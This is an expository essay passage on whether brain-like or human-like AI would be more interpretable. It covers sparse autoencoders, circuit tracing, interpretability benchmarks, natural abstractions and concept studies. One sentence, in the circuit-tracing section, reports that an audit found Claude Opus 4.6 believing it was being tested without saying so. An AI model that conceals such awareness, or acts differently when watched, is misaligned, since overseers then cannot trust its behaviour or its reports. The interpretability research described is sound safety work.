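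Convolutional networks are designed to use identical copies of each detector across the image, which leaves fewer distinct units to study. The early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. Brains have no known way to keep distant synapses identical, so a designer who wants more biological realism may have to give up this advantage.

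### What full access leaves unsolved

Brains are hard to understand because measurements are poor, methods of analysis are weak, and brains are complicated. Software removes nearly all of the measurement problem, but the microprocessor study showed that complete recordings don't make up for a weak method. Software also makes methods easier to improve, because researchers can test them on networks whose workings they know.

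Building a brain-like system in software does not make it less complex. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They suspect that brains also have learning rules far simpler than the results. A brain-like program could therefore have a short learning rule and still become too complex for anyone to understand.

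Ordinary networks are also software and allow all the same access, so this access is no reason to prefer a brain-like system. Interpretability is a reason to choose a brain-like system only if it is easier to interpret than a standard language model is with current tools.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe the first network's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. In the earlier example of superposition, two units stored three features as A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). An autoencoder could learn these three patterns and describe the activity (1, 0) as "A, at strength 1". But 2A + B + C also adds up to (1, 0). Training therefore minimises

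(reconstruction error) + λ × (total strength of the features)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The total strength is 1 for the first description and 4 for the second, so the autoencoder prefers A alone. A person or a language model then names each feature after looking at the text that activates it most.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If that guess is right, the company had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet.

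A feature's name can also be misleading. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both seem to represent green. When researchers suppressed one of them, the model's answer for the colour of grass became red. Suppressing the other didn't affect that answer but changed the model's answer for green's numerical colour code to the code for blue.

The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked which one in each group would change a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 using the examples that activated each feature most, which is the usual basis for naming features. Information about the features' outputs and later connections improved the score to 0.355. The test was small, but the usual method predicted what features do barely better than guessing.

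Cammarata thinks researchers didn't need this second network, because most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters are already understandable. If that is true, it is harder for brain-like designs to be more interpretable than ordinary networks.

### Tracing one answer through a language model

Features alone don't show how a model reaches an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, do this in four steps:

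1. Train a replacement for the model's neurons, made of sparse features that predict the neurons' combined output at each layer.
2. Run the model on one prompt, record the active features, and add "error" terms for whatever the features miss.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and keep only the most important links.
4. Change some of the features in the original model to check that the links are real.

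In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their attribution graph had a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This meets the working definition of interpretability for that prompt, because the researchers predicted the effect of a change and produced it.

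The method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues report how closely the replacement matches the original:

- In a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts that the model got wrong or found easy.
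- The features missed about 11.5% of the neurons' output in the small model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku.
- In one representative graph, features and input words supplied 80% of the input to the important nodes. But only 61% of the influence on the answer avoided the error terms all the way through.
- The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature affects another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of switching features off. The replacement predicted the effects of a change fairly well one layer later, but its errors grew considerably over further layers.

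The graphs also leave out how the model computes which earlier words to attend to. Given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature that marked B as the correct answer, but did not show how the model determined this.

According to Neuronpedia, researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the graphs. In another approach from Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one language model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to rebuild the pattern from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention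 it. Because the training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than true descriptions, the researchers checked the findings by other methods.

A theory about the mind can help interpret a network that nobody designed to resemble a brain. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*, reports that Anthropic developed a tool called the J-lens after noticing an analogy between some patterns in Claude models and a prominent theory of conscious thought.

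Full understanding is still a long way off. Amodei's essay set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team at Anthropic had moved away from its long-term agenda of fully decomposing models, towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason he gives is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

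### Checking the methods on known and random networks

Researchers have a ground truth for compiled transformers that they lack for brains. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know every step of the computation in advance. The resulting weights are much tidier than trained ones. InterpBench, from 2024, trains transformers to follow a known circuit, which makes them more like real networks.

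The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, also compares methods on ordinary language models. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's own neurons at locating a variable that the model uses. The best method was trained to find that particular variable, so it helps only if researchers already suspect the variable is there.

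Another check is to analyse a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), also by Méloux and colleagues, is named after an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had run many tests without correcting for the number, and a thousand tests at the usual 5% threshold produce about 50 false alarms.

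Méloux and colleagues got a similar result from a language model with random weights. Some of its activity patterns correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier could partly recover the review's sentiment from the activity. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so its activity carries information about the review even without training.

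Sparse autoencoders have this problem too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. A language model described each feature, and the researchers scored how well the description identified the text that activated the feature. In many cases the random copies scored about as well as the trained models, especially at the larger sizes.

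But features in the later layers of the trained models were less tied to single words, while those in the random copies stayed simple. *SAEBench* (2025) also found that autoencoders did better on a trained model than on a random version of it on most measures, though they did worse on one. So training does produce something these tools can find, but a high score for the descriptions doesn't show that the tools have found it.

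This control would be easy to run on the driving controller. A version with random weights would still receive camera features that change at every bend, so some of its cells would probably look like turn detectors. If training made no difference to the score, the trained controller would have a 1 in 21 chance, just under 5%, of scoring higher than 20 random versions.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

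Even a perfect method would need enough computing time. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the computing time needed for simple layered networks. One typical problem is to find a set of at most 20 neurons that, when run alone, gives the same answer as the full network for one input. A network with 300 neurons has more than 10³⁰ possible sets of 20.

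Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest circuit is intractable, as are many similar problems. Under a standard assumption in computer science, any algorithm that solves every case becomes impractically slow as networks get larger. This remains true for networks with fewer layers, and for searches that accept a circuit close to the smallest size. Finding circuits that work for every possible input is even harder.

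Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) proved in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* that finding such circuits stays hard even for an investigator who has a complete wiring diagram and can observe and intervene freely.

A less ambitious search is quick. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons, and removing all of them destroys the behaviour of interest. The investigator lists them in any order and removes the first 500. The next test removes the first 750 if the behaviour survives and the first 250 if it doesn't. About ten such tests find a point where the behaviour survives but removing one more neuron breaks it. The remaining neurons are enough to produce the behaviour, and at least one of them is essential to that circuit. But hundreds of the others may be unnecessary, and another circuit in the full network may also be able to produce the behaviour.

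These proofs concern the worst case. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against it. Very small networks avoid the problem. The driving controller's 19 neurons have 524,288 subsets, so a computer could test every one for a given moment of driving. Any network this small would have the same advantage, brain-like or not, but the camera network is far too large to test this way.

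### Recurrence, spikes and lifelong learning

Researchers developed circuit tracing for transformers, which pass each word through a fixed number of layers. Brain-like designs often work differently.

A recurrent network uses the same connections at every step, so an analyst has only one set to understand. But the driving controller takes six steps per camera frame, so at 30 frames a second, one second of driving would take 180 successive steps. An approximate replacement would soon be useless if its errors grew from step to step as they do from layer to layer.

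The closest evidence comes from language models that feed their internal activity back into themselves instead of writing out their reasoning. Méloux and colleagues cite findings that this activity often doesn't cause the answers it seems to explain.

Continuous time is a smaller obstacle because a digital computer solves the equations in discrete steps. For a liquid cell, the analyst also has to record the time constant.

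Spikes cause more trouble for circuit tracing, which measures how much a small change in one unit alters another. A spiking unit either fires or doesn't, so a small change usually has no effect and occasionally has a large one. Engineers train spiking networks by treating the response as if it were smooth. An analyst could do the same, but would then be explaining an approximation of the network. Averaging the spikes over time also gives smoother numbers, but loses their exact timing. Switching neurons off works as well in spiking networks as in other networks.

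Shankar and colleagues list combining spikes with large pre-trained models as an unsolved challenge. Analysts therefore have few large spiking systems on which to try their tools.

Lifelong learning keeps changing the network, so an autoencoder trained on Monday's version may mislabel Friday's features. Because the network is software, a developer can save a copy whenever it makes an important decision and study that copy later. At four bytes per parameter, a snapshot of the driving controller's recurrent part takes about 4 kilobytes, and one of a billion-parameter model takes 4 gigabytes. Snapshots are enough for investigating an accident, but to catch a harmful plan before the system acts on it, the developer would need labels that stay correct as the network changes.

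## Whether human-like cognition would give AI concepts that humans can read

Researchers who use circuit tracing or sparse autoencoders must still try to name the patterns of activity they find. This is easier if a pattern matches something people already have a word for, so an AI that thought as people do might need much less analysis.

The hope that human-like cognition would make an AI's concepts readable combines three claims: that the AI has the same concepts as people, that people can find where it stores them, and that it reasons with them in steps people can follow. The first could be true without the other two. Suppose one network describes animals with one number for how mammal-like they are and another for how aquatic they are, and a second network stores the same information with the axes rotated by 45 degrees, so that each of its numbers mixes the two properties.

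| Animal | Mammal | Aquatic | Rotated unit 1 | Rotated unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whale | 2 | 1 | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| Bat | 2 | −1 | 0.71 | −2.12 |
| Trout | −2 | 1 | −0.71 | 2.12 |

In both networks the whale is at a distance of 2 from the bat and 4 from the trout, and the bat is 4.47 from the trout. The trout would therefore be the odd one out in both, and the two networks would give the same answer to every other question about similarity. But neither unit in the second network means "mammal", although an analyst with enough labelled animals could find the direction that does.

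Finding the pattern for a concept in a network wouldn't reveal the network's reasoning. If someone asks whether whales breathe air, the network might infer that they do from whales being mammals, or it might have memorised the answer. The pattern for "mammal" could be active in both cases.

### Conjecture's plan to copy human reasoning

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from Conjecture, a London AI safety company led by Connor Leahy, was the most direct proposal for an AI that reasons in human steps. A chess program built this way, for example, would play well for the same reasons as a good human player. Conjecture planned to copy the logic of human thought in whatever software was convenient. It had no interest in simulating neurons, and regarded even a perfect copy of a brain as a black box. It called any computation that nobody understands "Magic", and aimed to use as little of it as possible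 and keep track of where it was used.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) promised workflows that users could read and edit, and that would use language models sparingly, for specific tasks. For example, a system that handles refunds might look up the date of purchase, check that it was within 30 days, and then judge from a photograph whether the product was faulty. A person could follow the first two steps, but a neural network would still judge the photograph. Similarly, people could read the rules that the Seaquest player used to choose between skills, but not the skills themselves.

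Chess is an awkward example for the proposal. A grandmaster often sees a strong move before working out why, and Conjecture acknowledges that much human intuition counts as Magic. Engineers would have to know the grandmaster's reasons to build a program that plays well for the same reasons, but people often misreport their own reasons.

In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024), cognitive emulation had become the last of five phases, after developer tools and a new programming language. One inspiration was Voyager, in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short programs and reusing them in later ones. One run produced sensible programs such as "craftChest" and "mineCoalOre", but also "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". Anyone who knows the language they are written in can read the individual programs, but a large collection of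 overlapping ones is much harder to understand. Leahy and Alfour saw this as the main problem to solve before such systems could grow.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing, and he joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI. Conjecture had withheld most of the technical details of its approach, and doesn't seem to have published a test of whether it made a system easier to predict or correct. One reader of *Cognitive Emulation* had objected that the plan was disconnected from other safety work and would matter only if it succeeded extraordinarily well. The idea remains largely untested, and the company's closure doesn't show that it was wrong.

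### Whether learners reach the same concepts anyway

AI systems might not need to copy human thought to have concepts that humans can read. John Wentworth, who argued that probability models are no easier to read than neural networks, is more hopeful about concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. For example, a balloon contains an enormous number of gas molecules, but almost nothing about any single molecule matters to someone across the room. A short summary, such as the balloon's size and pressure, captures what does matter, so any learner with limited capacity has a reason to use it.

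In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell work out when one agent's latent variables must translate into another's. For two observations X₁ and X₂, a latent variable Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). For anyone who knows Λ, neither observation says anything more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

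Suppose two grainy photographs show the same ball, which is either red or blue, and have nothing else in common. The ball's colour meets both conditions because it is visible in each photograph and accounts for everything that links them.

Suppose a second agent makes the same predictions about the photographs but explains them with its own variable, B. If B left the colour uncertain, then even for an agent that knew B, seeing red in one photograph would make red more likely in the other, so B would not fully explain the link between them. Any B that does fully explain it must therefore determine the colour, whatever kind of mind the second agent has.

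This is a strong result, but it doesn't show where in an agent to find a given concept. Suppose the two photographs instead show the same ball's size and brightness. The pair of variables for size and brightness and the rotated pair both meet the two conditions. The theorem guarantees that an analyst could calculate either pair from the other, but an agent might have no variable for size alone. If the photographs showed two balls from a batch that shared a size but not a brightness, size alone would be the natural variable. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents must still work out which words refer to which parts of the world.

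The theorem also assumes that the agents make the same predictions and that the concept meets the conditions at least approximately. Colours and pressures plausibly meet them, but it is much less clear that fairness does. A reader of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that an abstraction can be useful without being the only useful one, and that rival schools of scientists often describe the same phenomenon in different terms. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's programme, separates the hypothesis that minds converge from his mathematical account of what they converge on.

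In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a related prediction, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. They gave pictures to vision networks and the captions to language models, then checked how often a picture and its caption had the same nearest neighbours. Better language models matched the vision networks more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1.

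Some of that similarity may be accidental. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenged the evidence for it on technical grounds, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes this as a sign that part of the match may come from chance correlations, which arise more easily in larger networks. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that more capable networks agree more, even about the overall layout of their representations, but the trend weakened as the test required closer agreement. For instance, two networks might agree that a cat is more like a dog than a car, but not about how much more.

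### What similarity judgements show

Psychologists often study concepts by showing people three objects and asking for the odd one out. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Changde Du and colleagues gave this task to large language models, including some that also process images. They collected 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects, then assigned each object 66 non-negative numbers, which they adjusted to predict the answers.

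In a simple example, each object has two numbers, one for "animal" and one for "food". A dog and a cat are both (2, 0) and a sandwich is (0, 2). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives a similarity of 4 for the dog and cat and 0 for the other two pairs. The predicted probability that the sandwich is the odd one out is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰ + e⁰), or about 0.96.

The researchers could interpret the 66 dimensions, and the objects clustered much as they do in people's judgements, which is good evidence that the models draw human-like distinctions. However, the dimensions describe the models' answers, and a model could give all the same answers without having a separate unit or direction for any of the 66. The dimensions are also readable partly because the method doesn't allow negative numbers. Rotating the axes leaves every similarity the same but generally makes some numbers negative,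 so the method rules out most rotations.

Florian Mahner and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to activity inside an image network in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024). Many of the network's dimensions looked interpretable and similar to human ones. But the network relied mostly on how objects look, while people relied mostly on what the objects are. When compared directly, the network's dimensions only approximated the human ones and were less consistent. An analyst could therefore give a dimension a sensible name that fits its strongest examples but is wrong for other objects.

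The design of a vision network seems to have little effect on how human its concepts are. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that size and architecture had essentially no effect on how well networks matched human judgements, while the training data and the training objective mattered much more. Networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects. These findings cast doubt on the idea that brain-like wiring would produce human concepts, though the study didn't set out to test brain-inspired designs.

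Engineers can also train models directly to match human judgements. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a teacher model on people's odd-one-out choices. They used it to produce human-like judgements about many more images, then trained other vision models on those judgements. The adjusted models matched people better on both fine distinctions and broad ones, such as between animals and vehicles, and generalised better to unfamiliar images.

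The researchers present this as a step towards more interpretable AI, but their main tests measured agreement with people and performance. They didn't test whether a person could more easily find a concept in the adjusted models or predict the models' mistakes. Training on similarity gives no reason to expect concepts to match single units, since rotating a network's representations wouldn't change its score.

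Language models can also have human-like concepts without being readable. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed closely with people's ratings of 4,442 words on qualities such as emotion, but less well on sensory and motor qualities. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, apparently because it had also learned from images, so newer models may have narrowed the gap further. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that language models' representations of concepts predicted human judgements and matched patterns of brain activity, and calls this "evidence for biological plausibility". These were standard language models, and matching the brain did not make them easier to interpret.

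### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

Centaur goes further in imitating human behaviour. To build it, Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contain more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people.

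Researchers tested Centaur on people whose data hadn't been used to train it, scoring it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's actual choice. Its average score was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task or added an option.

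Critics doubt that Centaur reproduces people's choices by thinking as they do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people typically manage about seven, and that it could be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to pick a particular option, but Centaur often still chose as people had in the original task. It may therefore rely partly on patterns in the transcripts that have nothing to do with understanding the task.

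Even if Centaur passed every such test, no one could explain its predictions just by inspecting its 70 billion parameters. But Binz and colleagues used it to develop a better theory of how people behaved in one experiment, where they chose between two products using experts' ratings. The researchers had another language model propose a strategy, looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the strategy missed, and revised the strategy to account for them. They ended up with a short formula that combined simple rules of thumb and fitted the choices about as well as Centaur. As with the tiny networks fitted to monkeys, the readable result was a separate model that people could write down.

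### Reading human concepts in human brains

A human brain certainly has human concepts, so trying to read one tests how much those concepts help the reader. In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues turned brain scans into running text. Three people each listened to stories in a scanner for 16 hours, and the researchers used the scans to predict how each person's brain would respond to a given phrase. To decode a new scan, they had a language model suggest next words, and their program kept those whose predicted brain response best matched the scan.

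The decoder often recovered the gist. When a speaker in one story said she didn't have her driving licence yet, it produced a sentence saying she hadn't started learning to drive. But a decoder trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance, and participants could defeat their own decoder by silently counting or naming animals. In 2025, Tang and Huth cut the data needed from a new person to about 70 minutes by mapping one brain's responses onto another's.

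Two people can share the concept of driving, but a machine may still need to be calibrated separately for each person before it can find that concept in their brain scans. This is partly because brains differ in anatomy and scanners are crude, and software would avoid both problems. But artificial networks that learn the same concepts from different random starting points can also store them in different places.

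Researchers have since tried to use a language model's features to identify which concepts the scans reflect. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used scans of eight people who had each heard 200 sentences. They searched about 32,000 features, which a sparse autoencoder had found in a small Google model, for a few that could predict the activity of each voxel, a small point in the scan. Every prediction also used the sentence's surprisal, which is higher when the language model gives its words a lower probability.

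About 18 features per voxel were enough to predict responses almost as well as the model's full internal activity. In voxels already known to respond to abstract sentences, a feature for scenes and locations lowered the predicted response in 156 of 160 cases, and one for emotions raised it in 144. Other voxels responded to how hard a sentence was to process, and surprisal alone predicted their responses as well as any set of features.

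The method also found a group of voxels that responded to sentences about people, which earlier analyses had missed. Five of the eight participants clearly had such voxels, and 80% of those voxels were in a region that neuroscientists associate with thinking about other people's minds.

Lepori and colleagues then tested how well the features chosen for one voxel in the brain's language areas could predict another. On a scale where 1 is the best that noise in the scans allows, the average was 0.61 for two voxels in the same person and 0.49 for voxels in different people. The code is therefore partly shared. Most of the useful features also came from a set of the model's broadest features, which makes up only 0.4% of the total.

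These results support the idea that brains and language models organise language in similar ways, but only at a coarse level. Each voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so voxel-level data might hide finer concepts. The researchers also named the features by hand, and can describe a voxel only in terms of features the autoencoder found. Predicting that a voxel responds to emotional sentences doesn't explain how the brain understands them. The best available set of features for describing human concepts in the brain comes from an artificial network that doesn't particularly resemble a brain.

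### Chess ideas that people didn't have

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Thomas McGrath and colleagues still found in 2022 that they could read many human chess concepts from its internal activity, such as which side had more valuable pieces. This is some of the best evidence for Wentworth's hypothesis, although the rules of chess leave less room for learners to form different concepts than the world does.

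AlphaZero plays better than any person, so it presumably also knows things that people don't. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) went looking for them in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. Their method had four steps:

1. Take a position where AlphaZero prefers one line of play to another. Find a direction in its activity, using as few units as possible, that scores the preferred line higher.
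2. Collect positions that score highly in that direction and use them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that doesn't know the concept. Keep the concept only if this student then plays new examples better.
3. Keep only concepts that fit AlphaZero's games better than games between top human players.
4. Turn the positions into puzzles for people.

Four top grandmasters tried the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from practice at this kind of puzzle. Still, it is encouraging that players this strong seemed to learn anything new.

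The researchers found these concepts in AlphaZero before any person had them, so people can find concepts in an AI that humans don't already have. The concepts had no names, and the players learned them from examples. The experiment is less informative about concepts that are hard to teach, because the researchers discarded any that the student program couldn't learn. It also didn't make it easy to follow the reasoning of AlphaZero, which combines its judgement of each position with a search through many possible continuations.

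### What it costs to keep to human concepts

A developer could avoid unfamiliar concepts by building a system that uses only human ones. In chess this would make the system weaker, because unfamiliar ideas are part of what makes AlphaZero so strong. Conjecture itself noted that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, needed a great deal of custom human work and was still far weaker than AlphaZero. It accepted that its own approach would be slower, and it aimed for systems less powerful than superintelligence because it saw no safe way to build superintelligence. The argument works only if other developers also hold back, or if the limited systems are useful enough to compete.

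Limiting a model to human concepts probably reduces its accuracy much less where people already know the relevant concepts. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models, which first estimate a list of human concepts from an image and then base their answer only on those estimates. On knee X-rays, where the concepts were signs that doctors look for, these models graded arthritis about as accurately as an ordinary network. They were slightly worse at identifying bird species. A person could also correct a wrong estimate, such as the colour of a wing, and the model would update its answer.

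Teaching people the new concepts instead would preserve the system's performance, but nobody could learn the millions of features in a large language model. An auditor might need to learn only the few that matter to a particular decision, if someone could identify them.

Restricting a system to human concepts can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a bird classifier's confidence that a wing is red is 0.80 for one species and 0.81 for another. Both numbers appear to mean "probably red", but the final step can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers later found that bottleneck models do pass extra information through their concepts in this way. Someone who changed 0.80 to 0.81 because the wing looked slightly redder might then get a different species for a reason unrelated to colour.
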